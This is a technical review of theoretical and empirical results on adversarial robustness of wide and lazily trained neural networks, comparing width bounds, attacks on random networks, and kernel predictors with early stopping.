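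They justify the assumption by the kernel's universality, which means that its function space contains arbitrarily close approximations to every continuous function of the inputs. If balls with different labels do not touch, some continuous function equals the correct label on each ball, so the space must contain a function close to it. Some activation functions need an adjustment first. For example, the functions in the kernel space of the squared ReLU, max(s, 0)², all satisfy f(x) = f(−x), so they cannot give opposite inputs different labels. Adding a constant coordinate to every input solves this, because no two inputs are then opposite.

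A function in the kernel's space is an average over infinitely many random neurons, each with its own small weight change. A network of width m contains a random sample of these neurons, and the sampling error shrinks as 1/√m at all inputs at once. The network's nonlinearity adds an error of about R²/√m, where R is the total distance the weights move. A width of about R⁴/ε² is therefore enough to bring the error down to about ε, and the convergence theorem for smooth two-layer networks requires the same width.

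However, universality gives no bound on R. Gao and colleagues expect R to be exponential in the input dimension d in general, and regard the result as qualitative. For the squared ReLU, the one case they work out explicitly, the width m grows as 1/ε^(d+1), apart from a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data. The exponent arises because the adversary can pick the worst input. Gao and colleagues start from a known bound on the average squared error over all inputs, which falls roughly as 1/m. If the error reaches ε at a single input, it stays near ε in a small region around that input, because the functions have bounded slopes. This region covers a share of about ε^(d−1) of the input sphere, so the average squared error is at least about ε² · ε^(d−1) = ε^(d+1). To rule out such an input, the network must be wide enough to push the average below this value. For CIFAR-10 images, with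 d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the width comes to about 10³⁰⁷³.

Zhang and colleagues present this exponential width as the main weakness of the earlier work. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper called that misleading, because the exponential appears only in an appendix example and the main theorems are polynomial. The formulas in those theorems are indeed polynomial in R, but nobody has shown that R itself is of reasonable size.

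### Building one from steps

Zhang and colleagues write the robust function down:

f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · q(xᵢ·x), with i running over the n training examples.

Here q is a polynomial in one variable that approximates a step. All inputs have length one, so the inner product xᵢ·x = 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/2 depends only on the distance between x and xᵢ. Let r be the perturbation radius in ℓ2 and δ the smallest distance between any two training inputs. If x lies in the ball around xᵢ, then xᵢ·x is at least 1 − r²/2, and q should be close to 1. If x lies in the ball around a different training input, it is at least δ − r away from xᵢ, so xᵢ·x is at most 1 − (δ − r)²/2, and q should be close to 0. In each ball, one term of the sum is then close to the correct label and the others add almost nothing.

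Between these two values, q has room to climb from 0 to 1. The width of this gap is

[(δ − r)² − r²]/2 = δ(δ − 2r)/2.

Zhang and colleagues call a training set γ-separable if γ ≤ δ(δ − 2r), so γ is at most twice the gap. A positive γ requires δ > 2r, which means the balls do not overlap.

A polynomial needs a higher degree to rise across a narrower gap. Zhang and colleagues show that degree D = (24/γ) · log(48n/ε) is enough. The sample size n appears because the errors of up to n terms add up, so each must stay below ε/(3n). The coefficients of q can be as large as about 2^(6D)/γ.

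The rest of the proof turns f* into a network. Zhang and colleagues use an earlier lemma, which expresses such polynomials as averages over random ReLU neurons, to find a linearized network within ε/3 of f* at all inputs. The lemma had previously given closeness only on average over the data, which is too weak against an adversary. By their earlier bound, a wide enough ReLU network is close to the linearized one at all inputs. The total error is below ε once the width reaches some polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ). R is a polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ) and no longer depends on d. Together with the regret bound, this proves that adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network brings the attacked training loss below ε.

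### How much separation the proof needs

The result depends heavily on γ. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere (with one coordinate fixed at 1/2, as the theorem assumes), the typical distance between two inputs in high dimensions is √(3/2), about 1.22. Zhang and colleagues take 0.05 as the largest radius in common use. The table compares this case with one where the balls nearly touch, for n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1.

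| | δ = 1.22, r = 0.05 | δ = 0.3, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = δ(δ − 2r) | about 1.4 | 0.03 |
| (n/ε)^(1/γ) | about 15,000 | about 10¹⁹⁰ |
| Degree that suffices for q | about 300 | about 13,600 |
| Bound on the coefficients of q | about 10⁵³⁹ | about 10²⁴⁶⁰⁰ |

In the second case, the required width is impractically large even before (n/ε)^(1/γ) is raised to any power. In the first case, (n/ε)^(1/γ) seems manageable, but the bound on the coefficients is roughly (48n/ε)^(100/γ), and the bound on R grows with the coefficients. "Polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ)" therefore means an exponent of around 100. The theorem removes the exponential dependence on d, but the width it requires is still far from practical.

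It's also unclear which column is closer to real images. Zhang and colleagues plotted the distance from each of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and concluded that all but a very small fraction are reasonably far from every other image. But δ is the smallest distance between any two of the 50,000 images, so a single pair of near-duplicates can make it less than 2r. They handle this by dropping the few offending images and counting them as errors. Uniform inputs are probably also too optimistic a model. Pixel values are never negative, so unless the data are centred first, images have positive inner products and lie closer together than 1.22.

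Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the condition also requires images of the same class to be separated. The construction needs this separation, although robustness does not, because if two training inputs with the same label nearly coincide, both of their steps equal 1 there and f* is twice the label. The reviewer suggested replacing such a pair with one representative, which seems reasonable.

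Robustness probably does not cause the exponential dependence on 1/γ. Even as r shrinks to zero, γ is at most δ², and the required width is still exponential in 1/δ². Theorems about clean training need a width only polynomial in 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues do not close this gap. Lowering the degree of q would not close it, because the degree they use nearly matches a known lower bound, so an improvement probably requires something other than polynomial steps.

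### The capacity that robust fitting requires

Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to networks with any weights, not only those near the random start. It uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of the capacity of a family of classifiers. The VC dimension is the largest number k such that the family can label some set of k points in all 2^k possible ways. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can split the corners of a triangle in every way, but no set of four points allows this. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

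A family that can fit any labels on n points has a VC dimension of at least n, and networks with about n parameters can do this with a VC dimension of order n log n. But Gao and colleagues show that if a family can robustly fit every set of n points that are more than 2r apart, with any labels, its VC dimension is at least about nd/2. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that is about 77 million, compared with about 540,000 for n log n.

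The proof places d points in a tiny cluster, each shifted slightly from a common centre along its own coordinate axis. However the points are labelled, a hyperplane separates the positive ones from the negative ones. On each side, one can place a ball of radius r that contains all the points on that side, because the surface of a large ball is almost flat at the scale of the cluster. A classifier that robustly fits the two ball centres must then label all d points correctly. With n centres there are n/2 such clusters, and so nd/2 points in total.

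The factor d depends on the two balls in this construction nearly touching. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) let the radius vary and define the robustness ratio ρ as the radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels, so that balls touch at ρ = 1. Their VC dimension bound is of order n/(1 − ρ²). The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and reaches 3,072 only at ρ = 0.9998. On CIFAR-10, images of different classes are at least about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ and the usual radius is 8/255, or 0.031, so the ratio is about 0.3. At the same ratio in ℓ2, the theorem's norm, the VC bound would rise by only a tenth.

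A second argument by Kim and colleagues matters more at such ratios. If the first layer of a network has fewer than d neurons, it is insensitive to some directions of the input, and an adversary can move an input along these without changing the network's output. For one data set, consisting of the origin and the unit vectors along the axes, they show that robust fitting requires a first layer of at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) neurons. At ρ = 0.3 and d = 3,072, this gives about 280 neurons with 850,000 weights. Their best construction for arbitrary data needs about nd²ρ⁴ parameters, or 4 billion here, so the number of parameters required is still very uncertain. They also prove that robustness requires no extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, when ρ is below 1/(5n√d), but for CIFAR-10 this threshold is less than one ten-millionth.

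All of these lower bounds are for the worst data set of a given size, so a particular data set may need a far smaller network. The bounds are also consistent with the existence proofs, which use networks far larger than the bounds require.

### From training points to new inputs

A network that fits every training ball can still fail on new inputs, as f* does. If a new input is at least δ − r away from every training input, all n values of q are close to zero, so f* lies within ε/3 of zero and its sign is unrelated to the correct class. With uniform inputs, almost every new input is this far away, because it is about 1.22 from nearly all training inputs and δ − r is at most about 1.17. So f* has almost no robust training loss but predicts new inputs no better than chance. The trained network need not resemble f*, but the convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only compares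 their losses on the training balls.

Gao and colleagues note that in practice greater capacity helps robust training much more than robustness on new inputs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, offer an explanation based on network size. If the radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes, a ReLU network with nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can fit n training examples robustly. But low robust error on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a hyperplane separates the two classes.

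The example starts with a grid of points on a hyperplane. Each point moves slightly to one side if its label is +1 and to the other if its label is −1. The hyperplane classifies all the clean points correctly, but the shifts are smaller than the perturbation radius, so an adversary can push any point across. A robust classifier needs a boundary that bends around the grid points one by one. The labels can form any pattern, so a family of networks that handles all patterns must have a VC dimension of about the number of grid points. With only two grid points per axis and d = 3,072, there are 2³⁰⁷¹ grid points. The VC dimension of a network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network must be exponentially large. The full theorem shows that smaller networks have a robust test error above some positive constant on at least one pattern.

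Li and colleagues conjecture that the low robust test accuracy of real networks has the same cause, rather than a weakness of the training algorithm. The theorem is weak evidence for this because it relies on labels that vary arbitrarily from one grid point to the next, and natural image classes are presumably more regular. Regularity in the data already helps in their own analysis, where a network of size exponential in k (up to a factor of log d in the exponent) is enough if the data lie on a suitably smooth surface of dimension k. They cite evidence that about 10 dimensions capture the MNIST digits. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) shows that robust test accuracy has an upper limit, which may be low, when fitting the training set robustly is much harder than fitting it without robustness.

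### Overfitted networks that stay robust

Some networks do fit all the training balls and remain robust on new inputs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that there are infinitely many of them under these conditions:

- The two classes are at least 2r apart in ℓ∞.
- The probability that an input has label +1 varies smoothly with the input and stays at least some ζ away from 1/2, so that the better guess is never a close call.
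- The radius r is less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs.
- The distribution of inputs is not too uneven.

The excess robust error of these networks, compared with the best possible classifier, is then at most of order n(4r)^d. For example, a network that robustly fits a training example with a wrong label is wrong throughout a cube of side 2r. An adversary can push a new input into this cube from up to r outside it, so robust errors fill a cube of side 4r, with volume (4r)^d. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every network of this size that minimizes the robust training loss. Errors on clean inputs can be of order n(2r)^d, which is smaller by a factor of 2^d, and they consider a gap between clean and robust error unavoidable in this sense. But the lower bound is proportional to the best possible classifier's error on clean data,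 so it is zero if the labels contain no noise.

For CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, n(4r)^d is about 10⁻²⁷⁶⁴. In the training run that Shi and colleagues cite, the robust training error fell almost to zero, while the robust test error was nearly 50% and the clean test error just under 20%. Either adversarial training finds much worse networks than the ones they construct, or images violate the conditions. The second is quite possible. The full bound also contains a factor for the highest density of the input distribution, and natural images fill such a tiny part of the pixel cube that this factor could cancel the 10⁻²⁷⁶⁴. The condition on the radius is uncertain too. Shi and colleagues call it plausible because n^(−1/d) is nearly 1 for CIFAR-10, but that is only an upper limit on half the smallest distance between training inputs. A sixth of the distance between classes is 0.035, barely above the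 radius of 0.031, and images of the same class may be closer together.

The smoother the label probability is, the fewer parameters the networks need. If the label probability has α bounded derivatives, the construction uses about n + ζ^(−d/α) parameters, apart from a logarithm. With ζ = 0.1, this is about n + 10 when α = d, but about 10³⁰⁷² when α = 1 for CIFAR-10, where d = 3072. Shi and colleagues construct these networks directly from the data distribution, and their proof does not show that any of them lies near random starting weights or that gradient descent would find one.

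## Why networks that barely move from random weights can be attacked

Gao and colleagues assume, and Zhang and colleagues prove, that some network close to the random starting weights is robust at every training example. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict this in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They prove that, in their setting, an adversary can change the prediction of every network near the starting weights on most inputs with one small gradient step.

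The results are compatible because the networks start from different functions. A random network with an ordinary output scale computes a very steep random function, and training that barely moves the weights cannot flatten it. The networks of Gao and colleagues output exactly zero before training, and those of Zhang and colleagues output values very close to zero.

### Random networks are steep

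This example uses the same two-layer ReLU network, f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ bⱼ · max(aⱼ·x, 0), with standard normal input weights and an input x of length one, but each output weight bⱼ is now +1 or −1 at random. About half the neurons are active, and f(x) has a typical size of √(1/2), or about 0.7.

The slope of f with respect to the input is the sum of bⱼaⱼ over the active neurons, divided by √m. Each of its d coordinates also has a typical size of 0.7, so its length is about √(d/2). If f were exactly linear near x, a step of length 0.7/√(d/2) = 1/√d against the slope would bring an output of 0.7 to zero, and a slightly longer step would change the prediction. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the slope's length is about 20 and the step's is about 0.036, or 3.6% of the image's length.

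This also has a geometric explanation. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, where ∇f(x) is the gradient with respect to the input. In a random network this gradient points in a random direction, which is almost at right angles to x when the input dimension d is large. The output is therefore only about 1/√d as large as it would be if the gradient pointed along x.

The hard part of a proof is showing that the network stays nearly linear along the attacker's step, since the slope jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. When d = 784, a step of length 1/√d in a direction unrelated to the weights switches about 1% of the neurons, which has little effect. But the attacker computes the direction from the weights, so the proof has to account for this dependence.

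Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first proof for the ℓ2 norm in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The proof assumes that each layer is much narrower than the one before it. A random matrix that maps a large space to a much smaller one still reaches every direction of the smaller space after most of its columns are set to zero. The network's slope therefore stays steep throughout a neighbourhood of x, whichever neurons switch off there. An attacker who keeps following the slope will change the output's sign within a distance of about 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

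Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs. Some earlier explanations of adversarial examples depended on how the inputs are distributed. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, most of them lie close to the boundary of any classifier that splits the sphere into two sizeable parts. Daniely and Schacham consider such cases less interesting, since people can classify images without being misled by tiny changes. In their setting, a robust classifier may well exist, but a random network is almost never robust.

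In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) removed the need for shrinking layers in the two-layer case and showed that one gradient step is enough. For ReLU, the result requires a width between about d·log²d and exp(d^0.24). They also note that the attacker could replace the slope at x with the sum of bⱼaⱼ over all neurons, active or not. This direction is the same for every input, apart from its sign, but by the arithmetic above the step must be about 1.4 times as long.

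*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest one. This condition is mild as widths go to infinity but severe for networks of practical size. For one hidden layer, the proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (log M)²⁴⁰ neurons, where M is the size of the widest. If all layers are equally wide and the constants are set to 1, this requires about 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons per layer. The paper also shows that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows fast enough with d computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

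All these theorems exclude extremely wide networks, although the kernel theory is about the limit of infinite width. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes this restriction. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x, while Montanari and Wu need this only along the line that the attacker follows. Which neurons are active at x depends only on the m numbers aⱼ·x. The parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are independent of these numbers, so they stay random once the active neurons are known, and Montanari and Wu can work out the distribution of the output at the attacked input. Their theorem has no upper limit on width and also covers the random function that the network becomes at infinite width. Very wide random networks are therefore no more robust than moderately wide ones,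 although the earlier limits on width might have suggested that they were.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the result to random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, again without a limit on width. Its proof is simpler and relies on the fact that if a set contains a fixed share of all rotations of a high-dimensional space, almost every rotation is close to one in the set.

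### One gradient step against every nearby network

Random networks are not useful classifiers, so these theorems matter in practice only if the weakness remains after training. Wang and colleagues show that it does in two-layer ReLU networks when training is lazy enough. They use the starting weights described above, keep the output weights fixed, and consider every network in which each vector aⱼ stays within C₀/√m of its starting value, for some constant C₀. Ordinary lazy training moves the weights by about this much.

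In the theorem, the input x is fixed before the starting weights are drawn at random. With high probability, one gradient step of length of order 1/√d changes the sign of the output at x, and this holds at once for all networks whose weights are within C₀/√m of the start. It therefore doesn't matter how the network was trained, and even adversarial training on x itself would not help if the weights stay within that distance.

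The proof combines three bounds.

After training, the output at x is still at most a constant. The initial output is of order 1, and training changes the contribution of each of the m neurons by at most C₀/m, so the output changes by at most C₀.

**The slope is at least of order √d.** Its length starts at about √(d/2), and training can change the slope in two ways. First, the weight vectors move, which changes the slope's length by at most C₀. Second, some neurons may switch at x, but only those for which aⱼ·x started within C₀/√m of zero, which is about C₀√m neurons. Each switch changes the slope by a vector of length about √(d/m). These vectors are random and almost at right angles to each other, so their combined length is only about √(C₀d)/m^(1/4), up to a constant, which is a small fraction of √d in wide networks. If they all pointed the same way, their combined length would be C₀√d,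 and they could cancel the original slope. Wang and colleagues conclude that the slope's length is at least √d/4.

The proof requires the change in slope to be small compared with √d within a distance of order 1/√d from x. This holds for a single perturbation because only a small share of neurons switch. The proof uses a fine grid to cover all perturbations, as Zhang and colleagues do.

Together, the bounds imply that the output is of constant order and falls at a rate of order √d for long enough that a step of order 1/√d takes it past zero.

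The theorem concerns one input at a time, but it also implies a bound on robust accuracy. If the attack fails at each fixed input with probability at most γ, the expected share of inputs on which it fails is at most γ, and the chance that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most 10γ. So for any distribution of inputs on the sphere, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the neighbourhood has a robust error of at least 90%. The distribution can be the training set, so the theorem also rules out a low robust error on the training examples. The usual gap between robust training loss and robust test accuracy therefore can't explain why this theorem seems to conflict with the positive ones.

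### The widths that the theorem covers

The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. With the constants set to 1, no width satisfies both bounds for ordinary images.

| Input | d | Smallest width, d^2.4 | Largest width, exp(d^0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9 million | 140 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 230 million | 960 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 2.7 × 10¹² | 39 million |
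| Point where the window opens | about 3 million | about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |

With the constants in the proof, the bound on the change in slope falls below the bound on the slope itself only when d exceeds about 10²³, even for C₀ = 1 and a step of length 1/√d.

At any fixed d, the upper bound on m also excludes the limit m → ∞, where the NTK stays exactly constant, so taken literally, the theorem does not cover the networks that the kernel theory describes best.

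The upper limit seems to come from the method of proof. Wider networks require a finer grid, which adds a factor of √(log m) to the bound on the change in slope. Apart from a small power of log d, the bound is of order √d · √(log m)/d^(1/8). It stays below √d only while log m is less than about d^(1/4), which is why the limit is exp(d^0.24). Montanari and Wu avoid such a grid for random networks and need no upper limit. They don't treat trained networks, but a rough estimate suggests that the attack also works on trained networks at very large widths.

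### How much training can add

This estimate follows from the definitions that Wang and colleagues use, though it does not appear in any of the papers. The trained network is f = f₀ + g, where f₀ is the initial output and g is the change from training. The estimate is for a very wide network, with m much larger than d, in which every neuron stays within C₀/√m of its initial weights.

About half the neurons are active at any input, and training changes the contribution of each by at most C₀/m. So g lies between −C₀/2 and C₀/2 at every input.

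The slope of g is limited too. When the input moves by a small distance s, the neurons that stay active change g by at most C₀s/2. A fraction of about s/π of the neurons switch on or off, which changes g by at most C₀s/π. These changes add up to at most about 0.82·C₀·s, so the slope of g is at most about 0.82·C₀. This limit does not depend on d, whereas the slope of f₀ grows as √(d/2).

Let d be one million and C₀ be 10. Then f₀ has a slope of about 707 and g a slope of at most 8.2. An adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.01 can change f₀ by about 7, but g can never contribute more than 5. The adversary therefore wins at nearly every input, whatever g is. In general, the attack succeeds once the radius exceeds about

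C₀/√(2d),

give or take roughly 1/√d, because f₀(x) itself may help or hurt the attacker. The width has dropped out of this formula.

Without f₀, if g has the correct sign at x and a size of at least 1, an adversary has to move the input by at least 1/(0.82·C₀), or about 1.2/C₀, to change the prediction. For C₀ = 10 this is 0.12, however large d is. The attack therefore relies on f₀, the random function the network computes before training, and the theorem of Wang and colleagues cannot hold for networks with zero initial output, even if their neurons move no further than C₀/√m.

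Removing f₀ does not guarantee useful robustness. Fitting a difficult data set may require a large C₀, which makes the safe distance small. The function g may also be far from correct at new inputs.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also separate the initial output from the learned part. They study networks with a squared activation, Gaussian inputs, a quadratic target function and unlimited training data, and they measure non-robustness by the average squared slope. The linearized network is on average no steeper than the target if the initial output is removed. Their theorem shows that including the initial output leaves the test error unchanged but adds the initial network's full squared slope to the non-robustness measure.

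These last two claims can't both be right when m ≥ d. The linearized network's test error is then zero in the limit, so the network agrees with the target. Both functions are quadratic, so if they agree on Gaussian inputs, they also have the same slopes. The paper's simulations do show the extra slope, and it is unclear why. With unlimited data and no limit on how far the weights can move, training should remove the initial output everywhere. The initial output can remain when there are few training examples, because training cancels it only at those examples, or when the weights aren't allowed to move far enough to cancel it, as in the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

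### Zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues tested their theorem on the MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They resized the images to various sizes from 25 to 784 pixels and trained two-layer networks with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 neurons. Every combination lies outside the range the theorem covers, so the experiments test whether the attack also works where the proof doesn't apply.

In the first set of experiments, the networks trained on clean images, and training stopped if any neuron moved further than C₀/√m, with C₀ between 10 and 40. All misclassified less than 1% of clean test images. The smallest gradient step that changed a prediction shrank as 1/√d relative to the norm of the image, as the theorem predicts. The step was longer for larger C₀, which fits the estimate above, because a larger C₀ lets the learned part outweigh more of the initial output.

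The second set of experiments used adversarial training against PGD, with images scaled to length one. After every step, the algorithm returned any neuron that had left the allowed region to its edge. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, the networks were robust to PGD on test images until the perturbation radius reached about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images, and their robust accuracy fell to zero slightly above that radius.

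The estimate explains why the number is around 5. For C₀ = 10, the attack should succeed by about 7/√d, since g cannot exceed 5. So adversarial training seems to have come fairly close to the best any network in the allowed region could do.

Wang and colleagues then fixed the radius at 0.2 and the input size at 784 pixels, and varied the width and the allowed movement. Robust accuracy was close to zero when neurons could move less than about 25/√m. When they could move slightly farther, adversarial training found networks that withstood the PGD attack completely. The estimate gives only a minimum of about 8/√m here. The two experiments are not very consistent with each other, since 10/√m was enough for a radius just below 0.18 but 0.2 required 25/√m. Both thresholds are probably approximate.

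Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime, but whether it does depends on the width. With 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79. The values aⱼ·x start at a typical size of 1, and 57% of them are within 0.79 of zero, so that share of the neurons could switch. A network in which that many do switch is not lazy. With a million neurons, 25/√m is 0.025 and only 2% of the neurons could switch. If the threshold keeps shrinking as 1/√m, very wide networks can become robust on this task while their kernel hardly changes, provided the constant C₀ is larger than the attack can overcome at d = 784.

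The constant matters because the theorem fixes C₀ and lets d grow. According to the estimate, C₀ has to grow at least as fast as r√(2d) for the network to withstand attacks of a fixed radius r. No fixed C₀ is enough for all dimensions, though a large enough C₀ might be enough for any given dimension.

Telling the digits 0 and 1 apart is about as easy as image classification gets. Wang and colleagues argue that this strengthens their case, because one would expect a worst-case bound to be pessimistic on such data, yet the attack still followed the predicted 1/√d scaling. That is a fair point about the attack, but it is less clear that the successful adversarial training would carry over to harder data, where the learned part has to do more than separate two very different shapes.

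### How the positive theorems avoid the attack

In their two-layer theorem, Gao and colleagues use mirrored initialization to make the network's initial output zero. They describe this as avoiding a technical nuisance, but it also removes the function the attack exploits.

The allowed movement is otherwise much the same. If the total movement R is spread evenly over the m neurons, each moves by R/√m, which is the limit Wang and colleagues set, with C₀ = R.

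Wang and colleagues discuss this conflict and suggest that Gao and colleagues may be wrong to assume that the kernel's function space contains a robust classifier. They set aside some differences between the two analyses as potentially unimportant, including smooth activation functions and "tied" output weights. But the tied weights are the cancelling pairs of the mirrored initialization, so that difference is the decisive one.

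Their theorem also does not affect the assumption itself, because the assumption concerns functions in the kernel space, which contains no random initial output. The assumption still holds whenever the kernel is universal and perturbation balls with different labels do not touch, although R may then be exponential in d. If R is that large, the learned part could outweigh even an ordinary initial output, and a theorem with a fixed C₀ would no longer apply.

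As Wang and colleagues point out, the convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues guarantees little if every network near the starting weights has a high robust loss. This is the case when the starting weights are ordinary and C₀ is small.

Zhang and colleagues keep a random initial output but make it small by scaling the weights. Their hidden weights have size 1/√m, compared with 1 in the network of Wang and colleagues, and their output weights are ±1/m^(1/3) instead of ±1/√m. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so apart from the bias terms, their starting network is m^(−1/3) times that of Wang and colleagues.

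Their limit of R/m^(2/3) on each neuron's movement needs the same conversion. Multiplying by √m gives R/m^(1/6) in the units of Wang and colleagues, where weights start at size 1. This is m^(1/3)·R/C₀ times as large as C₀/√m.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical initial output | 0.7 | 0 | about m^(−1/3) |
| Slope of the initial output | √(d/2) | 0 | about √(d/2)/m^(1/3) |
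| Movement per neuron, if weights start at size 1 | C₀/√m | R/√m, if spread evenly | R/m^(1/6) |
| Most that training can add to the output | of order C₀ | of order R | of order R |

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires a width of about 10¹⁵ for CIFAR-10. At that width, each neuron may move by about 0.003 with R = 1, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁸ under the limit of Wang and colleagues with C₀ = 1. The network is therefore far outside the neighbourhood that Wang and colleagues consider, but it is still lazy because only about 0.25% of its neurons start close enough to zero to switch at a given input.

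The initial output no longer helps an adversary. Its slope is about 39/10⁵, so an adversary with a radius of 0.05 can change it by about 0.00002, while the learned part has a size of about 1. Even moving the input to the opposite side of the sphere would not change the initial output enough to overturn the learned part.

Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to any network that enters their neighbourhood when all its input weights are multiplied by the same positive number, since this does not change any prediction. The extension does not cover the networks of Zhang and colleagues, in which g can be larger than f₀ by a factor of order m^(1/3). Whether the attack works depends on the ratio of f₀ to g, and rescaling the weights leaves that ratio unchanged.

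"Lazy" therefore covers two situations. In both, the weights stay close enough to their start for the kernel to remain almost fixed. The attack of Wang and colleagues works when the learned part of the output is comparable in size to the initial output. In the robust networks of Zhang and colleagues, the learned part is far larger than the initial output.

### Trained networks of practical size

Bartlett and colleagues ask whether networks stay nearly linear after training. If they do, the same argument would explain why trained networks have adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham offer a small piece of evidence. They trained networks with 2 to 8 layers, and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to a length of 28, for which the theory of random networks predicts adversarial examples at a distance of about 1. For most of 1,000 test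 images, gradient descent found one within a few units. This matches the predicted size, but it does not show that near-linearity is the cause.

Measurements on larger networks suggest that it usually isn't. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measures how many gray levels (each 1/255 of the pixel range) one can change an image by before a network's response departs from its linear prediction.

| Network | Random weights | After training |
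|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 |

A common attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel by up to 8 gray levels. Two of the three random networks are close to linear over roughly that distance, but after training, none of the three is linear over even a quarter of a gray level. Adversarial training mainly reduces the size of the linear response, while the linear range stays between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels along the direction tested. These networks were not trained lazily, so this does not contradict Wang and colleagues. However, the measurements make it unlikely that a nearly linear function left over from random initialization explains why ordinary image classifiers are so easy to attack.

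## Kernel predictors trained on clean data: stopping early and fitting exactly

Mirrored initialization makes a network's initial output zero, so an attacker has nothing to exploit there. If the network is wide enough and trains on clean inputs, it closely follows the kernel predictor f_t. The robustness of that predictor depends on how long training runs, at least when the labels are noisy.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse this for regression. Each label is y = f\*(x) + ξ, where f\* is a smooth target function and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that a predictor whose training stops at the right time is, up to constants, as robust as any predictor can be. A predictor that fits every noisy label exactly has high error under attack once the perturbation radius is large enough.

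They measure robustness by the adversarial risk of a predictor f̂,

R_A = average of max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of (f̂(x′) − f\*(x))²,

where the average runs over new inputs x and over random training sets. The norm is ℓ2, and the inputs fill the unit cube [0,1]^d without large gaps or concentrations. Because this is an error on new inputs, a low value says something about robust accuracy. Suppose the labels are ±1 and 10% of them are wrong. Then f\* is ±0.8, and an adversary must push the prediction at least 0.8 away from f\*(x) to change its sign. The share of inputs where this is possible is at most R_A/0.64, so a risk of 0.064 guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 90%, judged against the correct labels.

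### The best possible rate

The results depend on how smooth the target is. For a whole number s, a function has Sobolev smoothness s if its derivatives up to order s have finite average squares. A definition through the Fourier transform extends this to fractional s. For targets with smoothness s and a bounded Sobolev norm, Hou and colleagues show that the lowest adversarial risk any method can guarantee is of the order of

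r^(2 min(1,s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The n term is the usual error of learning a smooth function from n noisy examples, and it remains when r = 0. The r term comes from the target f\*, which has a positive risk because adversarial risk compares the prediction at x′ with the correct value at x. If the slope of f\* is about 1, moving the input by r changes f\* by about r, which gives a squared error of r². When s is below 1, f\* can be rough enough to change by r^s over that distance.

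A predictor cannot avoid the r term by being flatter than the target. Its worst error at x is at least half the range of its values within the ball around x, because f\*(x) is a single number. A predictor close to f\* varies about as much as f\* does, so making it much flatter would make it inaccurate on clean inputs. Peng and Yang had already proved the same rate for Hölder-smooth functions, a slightly narrower class, in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025).

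### When to stop

Hou and colleagues use fully connected ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers. The kernel's function space then consists of the functions with Sobolev smoothness (d + 1)/2. They divide the squared loss by n, so the eigenvalues of K(X,X)/n now set how fast the predictor learns each pattern. Their stopping time is

t\* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

The eigenvalues fall roughly as j^(−(d+1)/d), where j numbers the patterns from largest to smallest eigenvalue, so by time t training has learned about the first t^(d/(d+1)) patterns. Noise adds about σ²/n to the squared error for each learned pattern, while the unlearned patterns add an error that shrinks as t^(−2s/(d+1)). The two errors balance at t\*.

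For d = 5, s = 3, n = 10,000 and σ = 1, with all constants set to 1, t\* is about 150. At that time, the predictor has learned about 66 patterns, and both errors are about 0.0066.

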